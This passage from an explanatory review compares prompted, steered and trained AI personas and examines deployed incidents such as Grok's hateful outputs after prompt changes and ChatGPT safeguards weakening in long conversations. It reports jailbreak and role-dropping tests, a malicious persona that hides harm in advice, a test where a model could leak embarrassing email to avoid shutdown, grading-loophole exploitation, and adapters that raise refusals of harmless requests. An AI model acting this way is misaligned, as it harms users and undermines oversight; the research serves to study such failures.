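When the user kept pushing against the rules, specific feedback was less successful. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof had GPT-5.4-mini name the constraints that a research proposal had departed from. This clearly helped only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where the share of conversations that ended with the model recalling the constraints correctly but not fully meeting all of them fell by 26 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B showed no detectable improvement, though the estimates were imprecise because each condition ran only once.

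Kruthof also tried checkpoints, two extra turns in which the model had to review the original brief. They reduced the same share from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B and from 99% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it changed by no more than four percentage points. All these models could already restate their constraints, so the reminders added little new information. The user's pressure also resumed after each checkpoint. Leins and colleagues found larger benefits, perhaps because a friend who asks about the school day exerts much less pressure.

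### Instructions that outlast their withdrawal

An instruction given once doesn't always fade, even when the user withdraws it. In *Dead text or binding clause?*, Zhu (2026) tested this with requests for code that included two, five or eight extra helper functions, one of which the user cancelled several messages later. Qwen3-8B still wrote the cancelled function in 1.1% of cases when the user had asked for two and in 40.3% when the user had asked for eight. Two stronger models showed no such relapse.

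The cancelled request could influence the answer directly because it was still in the transcript, next to several similar requests that still applied. This may explain the apparent conflict with the recurrence, in which a single push loses its effect. The number of turns since a message arrived is a poor guide to its effect if the message is still in the transcript and the model wrongly treats it as a current instruction.

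A one-sentence note that the requirement no longer applied reduced the relapses, and a placebo note did not account for the effect. The note about the requirement achieved about a third of the improvement that Zhu got by having software replace the whole conversation with an up-to-date list of requirements. Replacing the conversation removes the outdated request from the text the model reads, whereas a reminder leaves the request in place and adds a message that contradicts it.

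The software has to compile the list of rules, at least for small models. In *StateWise*, Llama-3.1-8B still followed cancelled rules in 11% of the turns after a change, and that rate rose by about five percentage points when the model had to list the rules itself first.

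## Prompted personas compared with trained ones

A developer who controls the weights can train a persona in, instead of relying on prompts and reminders.

Such training still often starts from a text. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the company's core objectives for its models. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that a user named Richard Weiss had already got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce the document in late 2025, although it wasn't in the system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic then confirmed that it was part of Claude's training. The document is more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of the system prompt that Anthropic published for that model.

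A developer could also send a text of that length as a prompt. At the last turn of the forty-turn conversation described earlier, it would still make up 75% of the input, compared with 4% for the 500-token system prompt. But the application would have to send it forty times, for a total of about 1.4 million tokens.

### From a prompted teacher to a trained student

Companies keep most details of their character training private. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version in *Open Character Training* and used it to train 11 personas into each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. Some personas were defined by their manner, such as humorous, poetic or nonchalant, and others by their values, including a loving persona and a malicious one that hides harm in advice that looks helpful.

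For each persona, the researchers first wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter" for the humorous persona.

The second stage needs a teacher and a student. The teacher, a model called GLM 4.5 Air, received the constitution in its system prompt and answered a set of questions in character. The student, which was the model in training, answered the same questions without the constitution. The researchers then used direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model to prefer one answer to another. With y⁺ for the teacher's answer and y⁻ for the student's own, its basic form minimises

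−log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

where x is the question, π is the student as it learns, π₀ is the student before training, σ is the sigmoid and β is a constant, here 0.1. This quantity falls when the answer in character gains probability relative to the plain one. The constitution isn't part of x, so the student has to store in its weights what the teacher read in its prompt.

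In the third stage, the student generated 10,000 self-descriptions, such as a Wikipedia-style biography, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. The output of a Llama model with a nonchalant persona included eight guiding principles and an explanation of its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The researchers trained the student on these 12,000 texts to teach it details of the character that ten statements leave out.

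The training had broad effects. To measure them, Maiya and colleagues gave the model two traits from a list of about 150, told it to adopt one without revealing its choice, and had another model guess the trait from the reply. They used 25,000 such choices to rank all the traits. The three original models' rankings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.44, which rose to 0.87 after all three were trained on the loving persona. Traits opposed to a persona, such as arrogance, fell in the rankings even though the constitutions described only desired behaviour.

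### Telling the model to drop the role

Maiya and colleagues then tried to make the models drop their personas. They added one of eight instructions to each of 500 ordinary requests, for example to ignore any role-play and answer true to the model's "real identity". They then used a classifier to identify the persona from the reply. The classifier's F1 score combines how many cases it finds with how often it is right, and is 1 when it makes no errors.

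Prompted personas broke most easily and often gave way to a generic helpful assistant. Activation steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Fully trained personas had the highest average score.

However, the added instruction has a different meaning for each model. A model with a sarcastic system prompt arguably obeys when it drops the sarcasm, because its real identity is the assistant that its original training produced. A model trained to be sarcastic has no other identity to return to. The test shows that training replaced the default character, as intended, but it doesn't show that a prompted persona would fade if nobody attacked it. The user's request in the test also conflicts with a system prompt, and some newer models follow the system prompt in such conflicts far more often than small models do.

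A second test used no such instruction. The original model, which had no character training, wrote the first reply. The trained model then had to continue when the user wrote "Tell me more".

| Model | F1 after the preference stage only | F1 after full training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 |

The first reply acts as an example of ordinary assistant behaviour, and the students followed it less often after training on their own reflections. But it is only one example, so the test doesn't show how well a trained persona would persist after dozens of out-of-character replies.

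Maiya and colleagues also report that trained personas wrote more coherently than prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen. The figure for Gemma was 56.5%, with a standard error of 6.2 points, so there may be no difference. I would discount all three results somewhat because the judge was GLM 4.5 Air, the model whose answers the trained models had learned to imitate.

Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to between 47% and 48% with both benevolent personas, so the paper's claim that only the malicious persona noticeably reduced general ability isn't quite right either. Qwen's score on WinoGrande, another test, rose by more than ten points.

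### One constitution, prompted and trained

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, compared prompting a model with Anthropic's constitution and training a model on it. They gave the prompted version a summary of the constitution in its system prompt. They trained the other version on about 18,000 documents that Claude Opus 5 wrote from the constitution's principles. Some were conversations in which an assistant gives difficult advice, and others were stories about a well-behaved AI. None contained a harmful request or a jailbreak (a prompt designed to make a model break its rules).

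They trained on these documents without changing the model's own weights. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a small set of extra numbers added to the weights:

W → W + α·BA

Here W is one of the model's weight tables, B and A are two much thinner tables, and α sets the strength. Lowet and Kurzeja also trained an adapter on documents about careful work that had no moral content, and subtracted it from the first, which removed side effects of the training format. The combined adapter had about 426,000 numbers, roughly 0.01% of the size of the main model, Qwen3.5-4B.

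The system prompt worked about as well as the adapter against simple jailbreaks in a short input. The researchers then inserted passages from old books between the system prompt and the attack. As the passages got longer, the prompt protected the model less, until the model did worse than with the same padding and no system prompt. The adapter, which acts on every token, kept working.

This is good evidence that distance weakens a prompt but not a trained change. Lowet and Kurzeja attribute the decline to lost attention, which could explain why the prompt stopped helping but not why it became harmful.

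The gap was also wide when an attacker built up to a harmful request over several turns. The combined adapters blocked about 30 percentage points more attacks than the undefended model, and adapters without the subtraction blocked about 15 points more. System prompts did much worse than either. In a separate test, the model had access to email and could leak embarrassing information to avoid a shutdown. Using the constitution as a prompt led to fewer leaks than a plain safety prompt, but the adapters almost eliminated them.

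The prompt contained a summary, while the adapters were trained on 45 million tokens of examples from a much stronger model. A developer choosing between them can reasonably ignore this difference, because no prompt could hold that much text. But it is a serious confound for testing whether the same words work better in the weights than in the context. The adapters also made the model refuse harmless requests 10 to 18 points more often, a somewhat larger increase than with prompting, and reduced its scores in coding and tool use.

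Training can also fail to instil a character that a model can adopt from a prompt. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes constitutions for a cautious decision-maker. The target behaviour follows a standard formula that gives an amount x the utility −e^(−0.01x). If x is in dollars, such an agent values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, although the average payout is $50. Every model tested easily behaved this way when the constitution was in its prompt. In training, Gemma models took on the character much more readily than Qwen models, which improved early and then stalled.

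Where the training worked, the caution persisted when the researchers presented the decision differently. In Gemma, it also carried over strongly from money to hours of computing time, and more weakly to lives saved. The amount of training mattered more than most details of the constitution's wording.

### Steering at every token

Activation steering falls between a prompt and a trained character. It can act on every token, so it doesn't depend on the model attending to an earlier instruction. If personas drifted only because the model attended less to that instruction over time, steering should prevent the drift.

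*DIAL* (2026) describes a small adapter that steers a model according to a written instruction. To train it, the researchers ran a model with and without the instruction and combined the two sets of probabilities:

π_α ∝ π_without^(1−α) · π_with^α

At α = 1 this is ordinary prompting, and higher values exaggerate the instruction's effect. Suppose there are only two possible words, and the instruction raises the probability of one from 10% to 50%. At α = 2, its probability rises to 90%. The adapter learns to reproduce these probabilities without the instruction in context, by adjusting the model's internal state.

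The experiment used Gemma-2-9B in conversations of ten requests. The model had to work a given concept into its answers, and judges scored how well it did this from 0 to 2. The prompted model received the instruction in the first user message. A third method, a LoRA, was trained on the same probabilities but needed a line naming the concept at the start of its reply.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 10 | Turn 10, instruction restated every turn |
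|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 1.27 |
| LoRA with a cue line | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 1.35 |
| Steering at every token | 1.55 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 1.62 (with the prompt) |

A model with no instruction scored 0.16, so by turn 10 the prompt and the LoRA had practically no effect. Both lost more than half their score at the second turn, which is too sudden for gradual drift. Gemma may have treated the instruction in the first message as applying only to the first request. The LoRA's weights encoded the skill, but it appeared only after the cue, which was missing from later replies. Training makes a behaviour persistent only if the behaviour doesn't depend on a particular piece of text.

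The effect of steering lasted longest but still weakened, even though the adapter ran on every token. Over turns 2 to 10, its scores averaged 0.65 lower than when the same requests were asked separately. Lost attention to an instruction can't fully explain this, because the model's context contained no instruction.

Training the adapter only on single exchanges seems to have been a major cause of the decline. When the researchers put one to four unrelated earlier turns before half of the training requests, most of the decline disappeared. On an overall score that also counts relevance and fluency, the adapter trained this way stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 for all ten turns, while the original scored 0.75 at turn 10. The LoRA received the same extra training but still lost the concept at turn 2.

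Repeating the prompt in every user message gave an overall score of 1.34 at turn 10. So in conversations of this length, repetition worked about as well as the improved adapter, which took 12 hours of GPU time to train.

### Training a model to keep to its prompt

Developers can combine prompting and training by keeping the persona in the prompt and training the model to follow it for longer.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, did this for simulated people. They wanted stable patients and students on whom other AI systems could practise, but a simulated patient with depression would often become cheerful after a turn or two of advice. They had models hold conversations of 10 to 60 turns and used another model, J, to judge whether each reply r_t was consistent with the persona prompt P. The consistency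 of a conversation with T replies is

C = (1/T) Σ_t J(P, r_t)

where J is 1 for a consistent reply and 0 for an inconsistent one. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Llama-3.1-8B for consistent replies. Consistency rose by 58.5% in open conversation, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. These must be relative gains, because a rise of 20.6 points from the original model's 0.82 for students would exceed the maximum of 1. If the other starting points are also those in the paper's comparison of models, open conversation went from about 0.62 to 0.98 and patients from 0.66 to 0.90. Consistency stayed high in longer conversations, and supervised training on example conversations achieved less.

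The same kind of judge supplied the reward and the final score, so part of the gain may come from the model learning what that judge scores highly, although human raters also saw an improvement. The researchers tested the model on personas from the existing set, so the results don't show whether it would be as faithful to an unfamiliar one. They also point out that their measure can count legitimate change as inconsistency, such as when a patient improves after forty turns of good therapy.

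Merrill and Srivastava (2025), in *Point of Order*, used much larger models, of 70 to 120 billion parameters, to simulate real meetings of an American appeals court, a school board and a New Zealand district council. Some models had only a detailed system prompt about the speaker, while others had also been trained on transcripts of the meetings. To measure drift, the researchers compared the share of remarks that a classifier attributed to the right speaker in the first and last tenth of each simulation.

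Fine-tuning cut the average change in that share from 0.128 to 0.080. The change was smaller in 12 of 18 comparisons. Chance alone would produce a split at least that large about one time in eight. Much of the benefit came from the court hearings, where the share fell by between 0.38 and 0.45 when GPT-OSS-120B had only a prompt. Many fine-tuned speakers became more recognisable as the meeting went on, perhaps because a transcript in progress looks more like the training examples than an empty one.

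A second measure was the share of remarks that would pass as the speaker's own. This share changed more between start and end for fine-tuned models than for prompted ones in four of six pairings, though always upwards. All the models saw at most the last 1,024 tokens of the meeting, so the study provides little evidence about system prompts followed by thousands of tokens of conversation.

Its most useful result comes from removing the system prompt. The table shows the share of remarks that passed as the speaker's own, averaged over models and meetings.

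| | No system prompt | Full system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 8% | 29% |
| Fine-tuned models | 29% | 57% |

On their own, the prompt and the training each added about 1.5 to the log-odds. Together they added 2.7, slightly less than the sum. At least here, the two seem to contribute separately to the same effect, as the Bayesian account of context would suggest. Fine-tuned models did better still, at 80%, when the prompt left out a list of statistics such as how often the speaker asks questions, so a prompt that helps an untrained model can make a trained one perform worse.

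### Character from the start of training

All the methods so far add a character to a finished model. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (*Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 2026) added one during pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of ordinary text. They inserted short first-person reflections, written by another model with a constitution in its prompt, into about 10% of the documents. They trained other versions with the reflections only near the end of pretraining, or with none. All versions then went through the same training to become chat assistants.

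The largest models had three billion parameters. Those that saw reflections from the start followed the constitution best and chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. In these dilemmas, seeing reflections from the start rather than late gave an advantage of about 4 points in a smaller model and 19 in the larger one. Late reflections worked at least as well for resisting jailbreaks.

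The early character didn't automatically become the assistant's character. The benefit in the dilemmas appeared only when the researchers rewrote the chat training in the same persona, a step they call persona binding. Something from the early training did carry over, however. When the researchers removed every chat example that cited a particular article of the constitution, models with early reflections still cited that article at 21% of the normal rate, on average, while ordinary models never did.

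Trained behaviour can also depend on context. When Minder and colleagues replaced the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the models' resistance to jailbreaks fell sharply, but their answers to questions about values barely changed.

A company can also accidentally erode a trained character by teaching the model something else, because later training changes the weights. After training on 60,000 examples from chemistry education, the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Answers to questions about values also got worse, though the models with early reflections still did better than the others. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the success rate back to about 2%.

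### Where prompts do better

Prompts are better than steering at meeting exact requirements. On 541 requests with rules that a program can check, Gemma-2-9B followed every rule in 73% of cases when the rules were in the prompt. Steering alone achieved 54% at best, and combining the two achieved 77%. In *DIAL*, the difference was largest for rules that require a certain word in a certain place, which the model followed 89.5% of the time with the prompt and 10.5% with steering alone. Text that must appear exactly, such as opening hours or a required disclaimer, is therefore better placed in the prompt.

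A model can also refuse a prompt. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, scored 0 out of 100 for expressing an evil persona when prompted to adopt one, because it refused. With steering alone, it scored 24. A filter that checks prompts for harmful instructions would have missed the steering, because the prompt contained no such instruction.

A developer can change a prompt in a minute, give different customers different versions, and go back to the old one if the new one fails. A small adapter is nearly as easy to remove, and Lowet and Kurzeja could vary its strength while the model was running. A character spread through all the weights is harder to inspect or undo. Anthropic's constitution is public, but finding out how much of it Claude learned requires testing the model's behaviour.

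The case for training also rests largely on small models, which are often poor at following system prompts. Lowet and Kurzeja directly compared prompting with a constitution and training on the same one, but only in models of up to eight billion parameters, and they didn't cover training of the full weights. The large models in the simulated meetings were trained to speak like particular people, not to follow a set of principles. A leading company could settle much of this by giving one large model its constitution as a prompt, training a copy of the model on the same constitution, and testing both after one turn and after fifty.

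Results from a somewhat larger model are mixed. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports on constitutions trained into gpt-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion parameters. The model learned arbitrary preferences, such as choosing a listed cheese or an American company, almost perfectly. It also exploited grading loopholes less often on simple tasks that stated the loophole in the prompt, but not on harder programming tasks. When it acted as an agent with a chance to do harm, two versions trained on rules caused harm somewhat more often than the original model, and a version that grounded the rules in values caused harm about as often as the original.

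## Evidence from deployed products and coding agents

When a company edits a popular product's system prompt without changing the model, every user gets the new persistent context at once. This is close to a natural experiment, a comparison that nobody set up for research, but it has no control group, and the company may change other things in the same week.

### One prompt for every user of Grok

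Grok is xAI's chatbot. People on the social network X call it by typing "@grok" in a post, and it replies in public. *Asking Grok* (2026) analyses 169,137 of these requests and their replies. Users made 79.8% of the requests inside existing threads, so Grok usually joins a conversation that other people have started. More than three quarters of users called it only once.

In February 2025, users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line and blamed a new employee (Fortune, 2025).

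A change on 14 May had a much broader effect. That day, Grok began answering harmless questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* reported that xAI traced this to a change in the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. In a statement that IT-Online quotes, the company called the change unauthorised and said it had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". xAI soon disabled the instruction. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the company also promised to publish its system prompts, prevent employees from editing them without review, and have staff watch for incidents around the clock.

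xAI did not disclose the wording. Grok itself produced a version, in which the prompt told it to accept the theory as real and reflect it "even if the query is unrelated". As *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out, Grok is not a reliable witness, because language models often invent such details. If that version is roughly right, the instruction itself demanded the broad effect. The incident would then show that a system prompt can change replies to almost any question, but not that a narrow instruction spreads to other subjects unprompted.

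### Two explanations for July

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic stereotypes, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The NPR report *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (Michigan Public, 2025) linked this to a line xAI had added to the published system prompt the weekend before, which encouraged Grok to make politically incorrect claims if it had good evidence for them. Users had also complained that Grok had shifted to the right, which Fortune (2025) linked to the same update. xAI removed the line on 8 July.

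The company later gave a different cause in a statement reproduced on a Dutch web page, *Groks instructies*. According to the statement, an update to other code began adding a set of outdated instructions to the bot's input at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. the next day. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* gives the same starting time and a duration of 16 hours.

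To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the prompt to see what each one did. It blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) also quotes. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread rather than its core values, and to reinforce any hate speech in those posts. Musk said Grok was "too compliant to user prompts", according to Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025).

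None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler. According to xAI, the persistent instructions made Grok more responsive to whatever users had written, and some users were deliberately provoking it. In the Bayesian formula described earlier, this corresponds more closely to an increase in γ, the weight of each piece of evidence, than to a shift in b, the starting point. The same instructions would probably have done little harm in a thread about gardening. xAI gave no figures for its ablations, so outsiders can't tell how much each line contributed.

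The timing doesn't settle which explanation is right. The posts came within hours of the code update and within days of the edit to the published prompt, and xAI began undoing both changes on the same day. Two observations favour xAI's account. The company reported that no other service using its models was affected, although those services also lacked X's threads. And according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, on 15 July xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers, but the article's list of Grok's troubles includes no second outburst. The two sets of instructions may also have acted together.

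When users asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, xAI explained in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). The model could retrieve posts from the single-day outburst in any later conversation. xAI edited the prompt again to tell Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on what past versions had said.

*The New York Times* came closest to a controlled test of Grok's prompts. According to The Decoder, its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to judge under the 16 May prompt but associated the left with more violent incidents under the 6 July prompt. A business version without xAI's editorial instructions gave much more neutral answers.

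According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), by 11 July the updates had moved more than half the answers to the right, mostly on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues. That third is only about 14 of the 41 answers, and some of these may have changed by chance. The test also leaves out the threads that seem to have mattered so much in July.

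### A length limit and a missing record

Anthropic has measured the harm from one edit to the system prompt of its coding agent, Claude Code. On 16 April 2026, it released Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code with a new instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal tests had found no loss of quality. After users complained, the company removed lines from the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

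An instruction about message length evidently affected code quality, possibly because the model works through a problem partly by writing about it. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems. The 3% figure comes from one of several tests, so it may overstate the usual effect, but both models showed the drop.

Users couldn't have isolated the instruction's effect, because the new model arrived on the same day. Two earlier changes had also made Claude Code worse for some users. From 4 March to 7 April, it used less reasoning by default. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions.

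The bug shows what can happen when text leaves the context window. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear old reasoning once, to save money. Instead, it did so at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier decisions, and users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices.

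Wan and colleagues found the opposite: small agents did better in their experiments when software cut the agents' history. The results may differ because their method deleted whole rounds, including actions the agent might copy, whereas the bug deleted the reasons for actions that stayed in the transcript.

### Long conversations with people in distress

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates the safeguards.

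This is a failure of trained behaviour. As in the experiments with many examples, training a safeguard into a model's weights doesn't guarantee that it will hold. OpenAI did not report how often this happened or how long the conversations were.

OpenAI published some measurements two months later, after an update that reached users on 3 October (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). It had built a new test from long conversations that were based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations. On a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader judged 91% of the new model's responses acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5.

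Small differences on such tests mean little, because the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also warns that its error rates on these deliberately hard cases don't represent ordinary use. It estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Even a rare failure can therefore affect many of them.

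OpenAI retrained the model, added reminders to take breaks and began sending sensitive messages to other models, all around the same time. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch to another model is temporary and happens message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025), so the weights that produce the replies can change partway through a conversation. OpenAI estimates that unsatisfactory replies about self-harm fell by 65% in actual use, but we can't tell from that figure how much each change contributed.

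OpenAI has since deliberately turned passing remarks into persistent context. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about warning signs in earlier conversations. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only for serious safety concerns and for a limited time. Without such a note, a request that is worrying only because of an earlier chat would look harmless.

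In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe-response performance improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In long single conversations, OpenAI's updates improved it by 50% and 16%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the size of these gains is unclear. If they are relative, a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which leaves some room for mistakes about a person's state of mind.

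Agents have a similar problem on long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer, but OpenAI published no figures for this either.

### Instruction files in coding agents

Coding agents are better suited to outside experiments, because anyone can write the standing instructions and inspect the resulting code. Claude Code reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and many other agents read one called AGENTS.md. Programmers use these files for rules that should apply to every task, such as how to name things or which tests to run.

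*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested how the structure of these files affects whether agents follow them. The main rule was to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". The agents wrote 16,050 functions across 1,650 sessions, and a program checked the code for the comment. In sessions without the instruction file, none of the 1,669 functions had the comment, so any use of it elsewhere was a response to the rule.

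The main experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five programming tasks, with 50 sessions for each version of the files.

| What McMillan varied | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| Length of the file: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Place of the rule in a 250-line file, in five steps from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| CLAUDE.md alone, with AGENTS.md, or with AGENTS.md and two further files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
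| No contradictory rule, or one in AGENTS.md | 63.7%, 64.1% |

McMillan found no detectable effect of any of these features. The evidence is strongest for length and contradiction, where a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. For position and the number of files, McMillan concludes that the data rule out effects above about six percentage points. That conclusion is too strong. The margin matches a calculation that treats every function as independent, but functions from the same session tend to succeed or fail together. According to McMillan's simulations, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a difference of 15 points.

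The contradiction was also rather mild. The second file banned ordinary comments inside functions but didn't mention the required "// @tracked" comment, so the agent may have treated the rule requiring it as an exception. A file that explicitly banned "// @tracked" would be a harder test.

Compliance varied much more between tasks. It was 71.3% when the agent built a new analytics page and 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The existing code had no such comments, so the agent may have followed its example and left them out. McMillan did not test this, and the tasks differed in many other ways.

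Compliance also fell within sessions, with each additional function lowering the odds by 5.6% on average. If an agent includes the comment in 80% of first functions, the odds are 4 to 1. After 14 more functions, they are 4 × 0.944¹⁴ ≈ 1.8 to 1, a compliance rate of about 64%. The decline also appeared in a second codebase and with Claude Opus 4.6.

The patterns behind the average differed widely by task and type of file. Compliance showed no clear overall decline in the task of adding a login system. In the analytics task, compliance in files for page components fell from 98% in the first three functions to 66% in the 4th to 15th and 14% in the 16th to 23rd, while compliance in files for whole pages and layouts stayed high. Among sessions with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, but 55% of later functions still had the comment, so the agent had not simply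 lost the rule.

McMillan noticed this decline while analysing the data and had not planned to test it, so it needs a separate experiment. Each session was also a single request, without the long exchanges and compaction of ordinary use. Even when an agent follows an instruction file, the file may not help. McMillan cites a study from ETH Zurich in which such files tended to reduce the share of tasks agents completed and raised costs by over 20%.

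### How many skills can an agent keep in view?

Programmers also give agents "skills", which are folders of instructions for particular jobs, such as publishing a website. An installed skill's short description is persistent text, included in the system prompt for every session. Its full instructions are transient, because the agent loads them only when a request seems to match.

In *@Skills*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) counted 56,804 published skills, including some duplicates, in July 2026. In one working setup, each description used 50 to 280 tokens, and 18 installed skills added roughly 1,500 to 2,000 tokens to every request. The researchers argue that an agent can reliably choose among fewer than 100 installed skills, and they recommend installing fewer than ten. Users would load the rest by name when needed, which puts the full instructions next to the current task. Most of the researchers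 work for a company that makes a coding agent built around this method.

Yin and colleagues infer the limit of 100 from studies of other tasks rather than measuring it. In one of those studies, the best model followed 68% of 500 simultaneous instructions. The comparison is weak because an agent only has to recognise the few skill descriptions that fit the request, not obey all of them at once. Its chance of success therefore needn't fall as steeply as the chance of following every rule in a long list.

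McMillan also found no clear fall in compliance between 25 and 500 lines, which gives little reason to expect a sharp limit in short files. But that experiment tested whether an agent followed one rule, not whether it picked the right skill. A direct test would install 10, 50, 100 and 200 skills and measure how often the agent loads the right one for the same requests. Yin and colleagues propose such a measurement as future work.

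### What outsiders can check

Real use exposes models to combinations that developers don't think to test. xAI had procedures for testing Grok before release, but Grok still ran with outdated instructions in public threads with hostile users. Anthropic's length limit passed weeks of tests before users complained. A bad answer can also have serious consequences for some of the people who use a product, and simulated conversations can only imitate those.

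But companies usually don't release the evidence that would identify a cause. xAI promised in May 2025 to publish Grok's prompts, but the instructions it blamed in July came from other code. Anyone who relied on the published prompt saw only part of what the model received and could easily blame the wrong line. Companies also have an interest in blaming a rogue employee or old code. They could make their explanations testable by releasing the full input behind a sample of the failures, with users' personal details removed, and the results of running it with and without each suspect line.
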